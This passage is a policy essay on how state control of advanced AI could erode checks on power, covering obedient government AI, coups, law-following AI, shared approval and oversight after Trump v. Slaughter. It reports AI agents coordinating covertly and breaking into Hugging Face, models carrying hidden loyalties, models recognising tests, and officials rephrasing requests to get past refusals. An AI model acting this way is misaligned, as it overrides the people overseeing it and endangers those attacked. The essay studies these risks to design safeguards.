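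Officials have several reasons to refuse an illegal order. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that the law protects American officials who refuse to break it, and that a later president's prosecutors might charge those who went along. Officials also have moral and political beliefs. People inside the government can also expose its secrets, which is how the public learned about the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect that government AI would, by default, obey its superiors and keep their secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work.

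However, rulers' need for human cooperation has a poor record as a safeguard. In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and few of the officials involved refused to help. Local officials also enforced racial segregation for decades. These cases don't contradict the first premise, which is only that rulers have to worry about refusal, not that people refuse at the right times. But the cases do lower the standard an AI civil service would have to meet to be no worse than a human one.

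### Five hundred officials or one model

Suppose a president orders 500 officials to freeze the bank accounts of the opposition's donors, and the plan fails if even one of them refuses. Each official is very obedient and refuses with a probability of only 1%. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone complies is:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

That is about 0.7%, so the plan almost certainly fails.

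Suppose 500 copies of one AI model do the work of carrying out a president's order, and all the copies decide alike, so there is in effect only one decision. The chance of full compliance is 99% if the model has a 1% chance of refusing, but only 1% if it has a 99% chance of refusing. The president's power to carry out the order therefore depends almost entirely on the model's training.

The effect appears well before AI has replaced every official. If AI replaced 450 of the 500 officials, there would be about a 61% chance that the remaining 50 would all comply, and about a 60% chance that the whole plan would succeed.

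| Who carries out the order | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 500 people, each refusing with probability 1% | 0.7% |
| 50 people, and 450 copies of a model that refuses with probability 1% | 60% |
| 500 copies of a model that refuses with probability 1% | 99% |
| 500 copies of a model that refuses with probability 99% | 1% |

Officials' decisions are not fully independent, because they read the same news, fear the same boss and watch what their colleagues do. A public refusal can encourage others to refuse, while firing one official can deter a whole office from objecting. If the officials always acted as a group and refused one such order in a hundred, each official would still refuse 1% of the time, but the chance of full compliance would be 99%, the same as for the obedient model. Real officials fall somewhere between acting independently and acting as a group.

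The example also assumes that a single refusal would stop the plan. If the president needed only 490 of the 500 officials, and any 490 would do, the order would succeed about 99% of the time even with independent officials, because only about five would refuse on average. The calculation therefore applies best to secret plans, which one person can expose by going to a newspaper, and much less well to openly illegal policies, where the president can replace five officials who refuse.

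Copies of a model also don't always decide alike. In July 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests set up a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, so several hundred did not. A model's decision also depends on how a request is worded, so an official who meets a refusal can rephrase it. If each new version has an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give him about a 63% chance of finding one that works, which he can then use on every copy. If a president made an illegal request to 100 human officials in turn, it would probably leak to the press.

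Even with these corrections, a model's training could matter as much as the character of a whole department's staff, so it is a constitutional question. American officials swear an oath to the Constitution, and statutes govern how the government hires and dismisses them. Congress has set no comparable rules for the models that may do their work. Developers could train AI to obey the law, but they also have a commercial reason to train it to do what officials ask. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusal to answer some questions against Anthropic, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it may lose government business if its model refuses officials' requests.

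### Three routes to a coup

The most direct way to escape legal limits is a coup, an illegal seizure of power by a small group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people, or even one, carry out a coup in an established democracy. They worry that heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies could attempt one.

A head of state could insist on AI that is openly loyal to him. If drones and robots replaced soldiers, whoever controlled them would no longer have to persuade an army to follow orders. Armed forces will probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but they could rush if they fear falling behind a rival. Loyal AI in civilian agencies could also help a leader watch opponents, censor them and take power in stages.

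An AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve everyone but favouring one person at a decisive moment. Someone who controls a model's training might be able to instil this loyalty, and ordinary tests might miss it. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. A government that bought AI from an apparently trustworthy supplier could then unknowingly bring systems loyal to an outsider into its own ministries.

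A small group inside an AI project might, without tampering with any system, have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. AI companies already have models that nobody outside can use. Such a lead is normally a few months, but in an intelligence explosion a few months could be the difference between AI that helps a strategist and AI that is better than every strategist in the country.

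Different people are best placed to use each of these routes. A president can demand loyalty from the army's AI, but a company trains it, and the company's head can influence that training despite having no army. A president who controlled a centralised project might be able to use all three routes, which is partly why Davidson and Hadshar prefer several projects to one.

Autonomous weapons might weaken the common objection that coups need legitimacy as well as force. In August 1991, plotters including the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over the Soviet Union. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, denounced them from the Russian parliament, and crowds gathered to protect him. Special forces commanders refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Yeltsin's legitimacy was important, but it worked largely by persuading armed men to disobey.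 Plotters with autonomous weapons might not have faced such disobedience, though they would still have had to govern a hostile country, which would have required either its people's cooperation or much more AI.

A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily also use people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, could then take power for itself. This risk should deter a careful plotter, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway and endanger everyone else too.

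### The unitary artificial executive

A president who controlled superintelligence could also gain a great deal of power without breaking the law. The US Constitution gives the executive power to "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must be able to control everything the executive branch does and to dismiss officials who will not cooperate. The Supreme Court has moved toward this theory since 2010, but no president has come close to having that much control. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2023) calls it "an exacting ideal", since one person cannot direct every official. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president "and nothing will happen".

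The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks AI could make unitary executive theory work. Presidents now have time for perhaps 20 or 30 big issues, and middle managers decide the rest. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which he calls "TrumpGPT". Agencies would run their memos and draft rules through it. The model could supply a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or an organic food label that the president had never thought about. Staff could occasionally check a few of its answers with the president to keep it accurate.

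Rozenshtein's evidence that this has begun comes from early 2025, when the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting the workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. DOGE later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. These uses are much narrower than running a government by algorithm. Rozenshtein infers that the same tools could assess loyalty or dissent, but he offers no evidence that anyone used them that way.

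He also describes four ways in which AI could expand what a president may do. AI-driven attacks might never stop, so emergency powers might never lapse. Officials could enforce every law in every case, though Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor violations. If an AI found every expired visa and ordered an arrest each time, immigration law would become much harsher without a vote. The government could send each voter a different account of the same scandal, because the First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech. National security agencies could use AI that nobody can explain in programmes that few people are allowed to see, which the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box".

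Rozenshtein's example of the black box doesn't quite fit his thesis, because Congress loses power in it without the president gaining any. In the example, the military's AI detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's military networks three minutes later, and the president doesn't hear about it until breakfast.

Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he argues that a president would gain more by drawing information up from the agencies than by sending his opinions down to them. He describes a single model in the Oval Office, connected to specialised agents for areas such as defence and the Treasury, each with its own secret and public data. The two ideas seem complementary, because a president who wants obedience has to tell officials what he wants and find out whether they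 did it. At present he relies on other officials for both.

DiNapoli expects few legal limits on such a model. Most current rules on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance of Americans, the Presidential Records Act might require the president to keep the model's records, and Congress could attach conditions to the model's funding. He also warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber around the president.

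Rozenshtein thinks AI could make government faster and less biased, but he argues that bureaucratic friction may be part of what prevents tyranny. Supporters of a stronger presidency can reply that voters elect the president, not the officials who delay his orders. If a candidate wins after promising to loosen the rules on wetlands, and officials delay the change for four years, voters don't get the policy they voted for. This is a convincing argument for carrying out lawful orders quickly, but it doesn't justify a workforce that would carry out unlawful orders just as quickly.

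### States that no longer need taxpayers

Governments also depend on their citizens for tax revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Most governments now have a financial reason to build schools and keep courts fair, because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, governments would collect their revenue from AI companies and lose that reason. Workers would also lose the power to bargain or strike. Drago and Laine think dependence on AI revenue could be worse than dependence on oil, since even an oil state needs people to run its army and ministries, and oil eventually runs out.

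Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the rich countries of the OECD in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide a similar share elsewhere, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. By that measure, a government that owned half of its AI industry, as Senator Sanders proposes, might reach that point sooner, though it would also have more money to share.

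The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat throughout that period. Both had been very poor in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which makes the resource curse look more automatic than it is.

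Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers are generous to their citizens mainly because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine respond that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that fear, so an autocrat with advanced AI would have no reason to copy Oman's generosity. If they are right, the end of the state's dependence on workers' taxes would do the most harm where the state also no longer needed human police officers.

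Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, has saved its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Pensioners are another reason to doubt the curse. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Everyone else might be just as safe without a job, as long as elections still decided who governed.

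Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that public payments would solve the problem. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it would also gain power over them, because they would depend on it for their living and it would no longer need their taxes. A legal right to the payments would help only if the government still had reasons to obey its own courts.

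### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how limits on power could weaken slowly without anyone planning it, through steps that each look sensible. A benefits agency automates its decisions because software is cheaper and more consistent than staff. An army adopts AI because its rival has done so. Politicians ask AI to draft a bill, then to explain existing law. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but voters and even ministers have less and less influence over what the government does. The law might also become so complicated that people could not use it without their own AI.

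Kulveit and colleagues argue that other institutions might not correct this, even though governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments. They argue that companies and the public would be handing over decisions to AI for similar reasons, and that power over one institution can be used to weaken another. For example, a very rich AI company could lobby for weaker rules, as tobacco companies did.

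The argument that AI could gradually make government less responsive to citizens is the most speculative of the arguments and the hardest to test. If the change is slow, people have years to notice that an agency has stopped answering letters properly and to elect someone who will fix it. The argument is stronger for the security services. If AI could predict and break up protests before they grew, citizens who noticed the problem late might have few ways left to pressure the government.

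### Rivals, courts and Congress would have AI too

Chan and colleagues make the broadest claim about checks on power, which is that governments, companies and the branches of a single state can restrain one another only while none is far better than the rest at planning and acting. An intelligence explosion could give one of them such an advantage. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace, and fear of this could push rivals to strike early. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Later, automating the state's main functions could reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs.

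Chan and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. AI may far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in all of them, which would give society more time to respond. Capabilities might also spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power. If the opposition, the newspapers and the courts had AI nearly as good as the president's, they could find illegal orders among documents too numerous for human staff to read.

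How well this works depends on who gets the best models, and when. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos to only about 50 selected partners. Under the June review order, the government may see some models up to 30 days before release. According to Stanger (2026, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*), the National Security Agency chooses these models through a classified process. The order gives Congress and the courts no similar access. A 30-day lead means little at today's pace. But Chan and colleagues calculate that progress might run ten times as fast after full automation of AI research, and 30 days would then bring about as much progress as ten months do now.

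Congress and the courts would also find AI harder to use than a president would. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Congress has hundreds of members with conflicting interests, while the executive can act as one. Government AI could finish an illegal operation before a judge could forbid it, and if it worked online without identifying itself, the victim might not know whom to sue. AI could help judges read evidence and write rulings faster, but they would still need others to enforce them. If the marshals and soldiers were machines that obeyed the president, this help would do little to limit the president's power.

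### How much government work AI does now

The second premise is still mostly a forecast. As of 13 April 2026, the US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, with 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. A tool that summarises meetings counts the same as one that decides who gets a benefit, so the total doesn't show how many officials a president could now do without. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily, and that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

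The armed forces may be adopting AI faster. DiNapoli reports that the Pentagon has released its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and that senior army officials have begun to use AI in making decisions. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people on Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse military video, can do work that once took 2,000. If each person independently had a 1% chance of refusing an illegal task, the chance that all 20 would comply is about 82%. The chance that all 2,000 would comply is practically zero. Nobody has accused the Maven staff of doing anything illegal, but the example shows how AI can greatly reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, even when people still hold every important post.

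Office work will probably change before physical work. AI can already read files and write letters, but an arrest still takes police officers, and Drago and Laine expect robots to develop more slowly than software. A government might therefore be able to identify every dissident years before it could detain them without human help. In the meantime, it could still do a great deal of harm by canceling passports or freezing bank accounts, neither of which requires police officers.

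Slow adoption can also put checks on power at risk. An agency that ignored AI for years and then automated everything in a crisis would have had little time to learn what its systems would refuse to do. Intense competition with China or an intelligence explosion could cause such a rush.

### Private companies could seize power as well

Even if these arguments are right, private control may still be unsafe. The political scientist Allison Stanger argues that a few AI companies already make decisions of constitutional importance that the public can neither vote on nor appeal. She writes that Anthropic may have acted responsibly in deciding who could use Mythos, but that a single company made the decision. Stanger compares the companies to the East India Company, a private business that collected taxes and commanded armies in India until the British Crown took over. She also objects to the US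 government's secret review of models, and wants many local institutions, such as public libraries, to run their own AI.

The comparison exaggerates what AI companies can do now. They cannot tax anyone or command troops, and a court can order them to stop. In November 2026 Nvidia's board chose the chief executive the President wanted, which suggests that the government still has influence over the industry. But a company's leaders are closer than any politician to the training of its models, so they have the best opportunity to give the models hidden loyalties. The government might then install those models in its own agencies. The company's leaders would also be the first to have superintelligence if their company built it.

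State control would make it harder for a company's leaders to use AI against the government. It would also give the government's leaders the same AI, along with the army, the police and the tax records they already have.

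## Safeguards inside a state that controls advanced AI

If AI takes over work that officials could once refuse to do, one remedy is to build AI that also refuses. Other proposals would require several people to approve the most dangerous uses of AI, or give the president's rivals strong AI of their own. Most of these safeguards need people whom the president cannot dismiss at will, and the Supreme Court greatly reduced their number in June 2026.

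### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes legally requiring AI agents to obey the law wherever the stakes are high, above all in government. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. If an official asked it to find out who had leaked a memo, it might compare the copies that different people received, but it would not break into a reporter's email. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

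Law-following AI has a basis in the ordinary law on people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) quotes O'Keefe and his co-authors' point that this law assumes agents keep their own duty to obey the law. For example, a driver who speeds on the boss's orders still gets the fine. AI systems have no legal duties today, so O'Keefe and his co-authors would create some. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a less drastic option is to design AI to follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same job.

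Punishing officials who misuse AI would be a weaker safeguard. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), officials often have immunity from lawsuits, public funds pay the damages, and a president can pardon crimes. Human officials still fear prison, disgrace or a hostile congressional hearing, but an AI by default does not. Scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private users of AI, but few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

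A government could train its AI to follow moral principles instead, but then whoever chose the principles could overrule elected leaders. Laws have a better claim to obedience because legislatures pass them and courts settle disputes about their meaning. But the law permits many bad things. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), so a law-following AI might have helped carry it out. Kolt and colleagues therefore call obedience to the law a "lower bound".

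AI systems can already read statutes and court rulings, so programmers would not have to translate the law into code, though older proposals assumed they would. But a system that understands the law may still break it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the government should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even under orders to break it, before giving them any power. Verifying this is hard because, as Kolt and colleagues note, some systems recognise when they are being tested.

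Congress could enforce the rule by refusing to fund agents that had not passed such tests. If a private company supplies the model, officials who want a more obedient one have to persuade the company to train it. But a centralised state project could do the retraining itself, so the safeguard would also need limits on who may change the weights.

### Unsettled law

A president who wants to do something new can often find a legal question that no court has answered. Someone then has to decide how the AI should treat that question. Kolt and colleagues list some of the choices: which country's laws apply, which areas of law the AI must follow, and how it should interpret those laws. An AI that reads a surveillance statute literally may allow a search that an AI guided by the statute's purpose would refuse.

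The easiest approach for the government is to have its own lawyers decide whether an order to a model is lawful. An executive order of February 2025 already makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees. A model that followed the same rule would treat almost any order of unsettled legality as lawful if the president said it was. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in a secret opinion, which the department withdrew two years later. A model that deferred to the department would have accepted the opinion for those two years.

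Leaving the decision to the developer would give this power to a company or a project's engineers, whom nobody elected. The courts would be a better choice, but federal judges decide only actual disputes and do not advise on hypothetical ones. Congress could create a special tribunal to answer urgent questions, or extend the system of warrants, in which a judge approves a particular search beforehand.

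When the law is unclear, a sensible default would depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose it is unclear whether an agency may use AI to sort applications for farm loans. The model could go ahead and record the doubt, because a court can correct the result later. If it is unclear whether the agency may read private messages, the model should wait for a judge, since nobody can make the agency forget what it has read. Waiting would sometimes delay lawful policies, and the president's supporters would fairly complain if the model treated every new policy as legally doubtful.

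### Public rules for government models

AI companies train their models on written rules about how to behave, but Kolt and colleagues complain that companies often choose these rules opaquely and with little public scrutiny. Congress could require the government to publish the rules for its own models and every change to them, much as agencies publish regulations. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who studied how AI could help a small group seize power, suggest a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests.

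Publishing a model's rules would make it harder to train the model openly to favour the president, and would give auditors and courts a standard to compare its behaviour with. An applicant who lost a benefit could argue in court that the model had departed from its published rules.

The government might keep a second set of rules secret, however. After 2006 the US government collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a published statute, which a secret court had allowed it to read very broadly. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Even complete published rules could fail to describe the model, because training does not always produce the behaviour its designers wanted, and a hidden loyalty would not appear in any document.

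### Approval by several people

For the most sensitive uses, the law could require several people to agree before a model acts. American missile crews already follow a rule like this, so one officer cannot launch a missile alone. Engineers could build the rule into the AI system by splitting a digital key among the approvers, so that the model could not reach a new database until enough of them used their parts.

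The number of approvers matters less than whether they depend on the same person. Suppose a president chooses three loyal officials, each of whom would refuse an abusive request with a probability of 2%, and they decide independently. The chance that all three approve is:

0.98³ ≈ 0.94

If a judge who would refuse half of such requests replaces one of them, the chance falls by almost half:

0.98² × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

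Before federal investigators can wiretap someone, a senior Justice Department official must authorise the application and a judge must approve it. The judge serves for life, so the president cannot punish a refusal.

Shared approval works badly when there is no time to get it, as in a fast cyberattack, so any workable law would need an emergency exception. A president could then call everything an emergency. Surveillance law deals with this risk by allowing some emergency wiretaps but requiring the government to apply to a judge soon afterwards.

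### Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a central project

The most detailed plan for safeguards inside a state programme is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but asks how to make a central project safer if it does.

Her plan relies on a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding powers. She models it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a smaller board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints the members of both with the Senate's consent, and at most three of the weapons board's five members may belong to one party. The AI project's technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before they began training it, when the first phase of training ended, before the project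 used it internally, and before anyone gave it access to more systems or data.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Senior staff would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would decide if they could not resolve the concern. The president could also order a halt. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which within a year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

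A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and another would check whether the project followed its own safety rules. The plan would also limit automated AI research and set up a laboratory to develop ways of verifying international agreements. A geopolitics division would track foreign AI projects and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

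These measures seem well suited to preventing accidents but would do less against a president who misused a model that worked perfectly. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, partly so that it did not become too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse says the wider danger of concentrated power is beyond her report's scope. The requirement to get approval before a model gains access to new data might catch some abuses, but only if Congress told the board to consider civil liberties.

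### Trump v. Slaughter

Hastings-Woodhouse published her plan nine months before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC members.

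Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it for him. He counted the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue in court as executive power. The Court's three liberal justices dissented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

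A commission that ran a state AI programme would almost certainly use executive power too, especially if it licensed private developers or supplied AI to the army. Members of the 1946 Atomic Energy Commission had the same protection from dismissal that FTC members have now lost, so Congress probably could not give it to members of an AI commission. A commission could still run the programme, but the president could dismiss its members for disagreeing with him.

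The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep in place an order that stops Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia. But the Court explained the Federal Reserve's special position by its resemblance to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, and an AI commission has no comparable historical predecessor.

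Congress could also charter a laboratory that holds no government power. The Supreme Court noted that Congress has chartered Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, neither of which exercises executive power. Such a laboratory could perhaps have directors whom the president could not dismiss. Its research would be independent, but the executive would decide how to use any model the laboratory gave it.

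Voting rules may be more useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission may act. If seats were divided between the parties, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other party.

The wording of the voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose a board has five seats and the president dismisses the two members who oppose him. If the law requires two thirds of the members then in office, the remaining three can approve anything. If it requires four of the five seats, they can approve nothing, and the president loses the use of the model until the Senate confirms replacements. He could still nominate friendly members of the other party, and a Senate that supported him might confirm them. He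 might also argue that Congress cannot make the commander in chief wait for a board's permission to use a weapon.

Justice Neil Gorsuch also noted in his concurring opinion that if Congress tries to take powers back from an agency, the president will probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this problem by giving the AI programme its powers for only two years at a time. The powers would then end unless both houses voted to renew them, and the president could not use a veto to extend them.

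### Auditors and whistleblowers

Independent auditors could examine a model for hidden loyalties and check the record of what officials asked it to do. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who oversaw the 2008 bank rescue. Inspectors general can demand documents and must report to Congress. But they work inside the executive branch, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

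An auditor inside the legislature would be safer. *Slaughter* lets Congress create independent bodies to help with its own work, and the Court cited an earlier ruling that this work can include investigating and gathering information. The Government Accountability Office already audits federal programmes for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Such an auditor could only report its findings. It could not order the programme to stop, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The law would therefore have to give the auditor a copy of the model and the usage records automatically, so that officials could not delay an audit by refusing access.

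Auditors can also miss things that the staff know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees challenge a technical decision before a three-person panel, ideally drawn from outside their chain of command, and then appeal the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a similar process for the AI project, in which another person could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

Current whistleblower law is poorly suited to AI. It protects a contractor who reports "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but an engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers may be unable to prove a specific danger. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. To guard against political abuse, the law would also have to protect people who disclose evidence that someone had used a model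 against citizens, even when nobody's safety was at risk.

The protection depends on the body that enforces it. Federal employees who lose their jobs can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court had already let Trump remove members of that board, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. *Slaughter* may also weaken the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, though the Congressional Research Service treats that question as open. Until a court settles it, an engineer on a state AI programme would take a serious risk by reporting the president's staff. A right to sue in an ordinary federal court, before a judge with life tenure, would be more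 reliable.

### AI for the president's rivals

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to divide power more broadly. In *The Digital Gorilla*, they treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses. They sort power into five kinds (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and want institutions that let the four actors check one another in all five.

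The paper's list is useful because constitutions divide some kinds of power much better than others. For example, the US Constitution gives Congress control of public money but does little to stop the executive from knowing far more than everyone else. A president with exclusive use of the best AI would have a large advantage in what the paper calls epistemic power.

The idea of a fourth actor works less well for a state-run model. An AI that does whatever the president wants is part of the state and cannot check it. It could become a check only if it refused some orders. Officials might also blame the AI for their own decisions, although Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors say they mean to describe what AI does and do not regard it as a person.

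Congress could reduce the president's advantage by requiring the programme to give the legislature, the courts and the opposition the same model on the same day the White House gets it. Their staff could use it to look for illegal orders or draft questions for a hearing. Britain offers a modest precedent. Since 1975 it has given opposition parties public money for their work in Parliament, because the government has the civil service to help it.

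Congress and the courts would need to run AI on their own computers. If the executive ran the AI for Congress, it could read every question the opposition asked. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation programme. The executive could also secretly give Congress a weaker model than its own. An auditor could compare the two, but would not detect a better model that the executive had concealed.

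Sharing the model with hundreds of legislators and their staff would also give spies many more chances to steal it, and a party might use the model's hacking abilities against its rivals. Congress could give everyone the full model for research and analysis, but restrict its use for hacking and weapons design equally for all users outside a few approved programmes. The armed forces would then have abilities that the opposition lacked, so shared access cannot replace shared approval.

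### Public shares without political votes

Governments that own stakes in AI companies could hold the shares in a separate fund without voting rights. This would prevent a president from using the shares to choose executives or to demand friendlier answers from a model. If AI regulators had no role in the fund, they would also have less reason to protect its investments.

The United States already does something similar with the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement fund for federal employees that owns shares in thousands of companies. The law forbids its board and every other government agency to vote those shares, and outside investment managers vote them instead. An AI fund could follow the same rule or hold non-voting shares. The second option is safer after *Slaughter*, because the president might be able to dismiss the fund's managers but would gain no votes by doing so.

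Other shareholders would have a strong reason to enforce the ban and could sue if officials broke it. They could do little about informal pressure, which officials can apply without owning shares. Trump, for example, publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign before the government bought its stake in the company. Denying the fund votes also wouldn't limit the government's use of a model it runs itself.

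### If a president ordered a model to monitor his opponents

In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe.

Suppose a future president orders a state-run model to read the messages and bank records of 500 opposition politicians and donors, and to report on them every week. The model's training would be the first safeguard, because an aide could type the order before anyone else knew about it. The law on private messages is fairly clear, since the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap Americans it considers a domestic threat. A law-following model should therefore refuse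 and automatically send a record of the request to the auditor in Congress.

The aide might then ask only for a summary of what the 500 people had posted publicly, which would not require a warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people use their right to free speech, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. The aide could say he was investigating foreign influence, and the model might be unable to tell that this was a pretext. The programme could also retrain the model to accept such requests.

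If the model complied, the next safeguard for private data would be shared approval. The model could not open the bank records until a judge and the programme's board had used their parts of the key. The president could dismiss the board members who refused, but the database would stay locked if the rule required four of the five seats to approve. He could not dismiss the judge. Shared approval would not protect the public posts, because nobody needs a key to read them.

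The president might order engineers to bypass the lock. Dozens of people might have to know about this, and any of them could go to the auditor or a member of Congress. If they all stayed silent, the auditor could still find the searches in the usage records, unless the engineers had altered them. An outside copy that updated automatically would make altering the records much harder.

The records would also help the victims in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was certain to monitor them. A politician who found her name in the records could show that the government had monitored her, and a judge could order the monitoring to stop.

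If the president ignored the judge, Congress could cut off the programme's money or impeach him. Opposition members of Congress could use their own copy of the model to find every search and publish the list, but convicting him would still take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If the president's party protected him, the remaining safeguard would be the next election, and he would enter it knowing what his opponents had been planning.

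## Proposals for a jointly owned international AI project

Some researchers want several states to own or direct the most advanced AI together, partly because a president can dismiss commissioners who get in his way but not the leader of another country, such as the prime minister of Japan. Such a project would be a form of multilateral control, in which several states own, direct or restrict advanced AI under agreed rules. Its members would need to trust one another more than the parties to a treaty that only banned or inspected certain work, because they would be building the most dangerous systems together.

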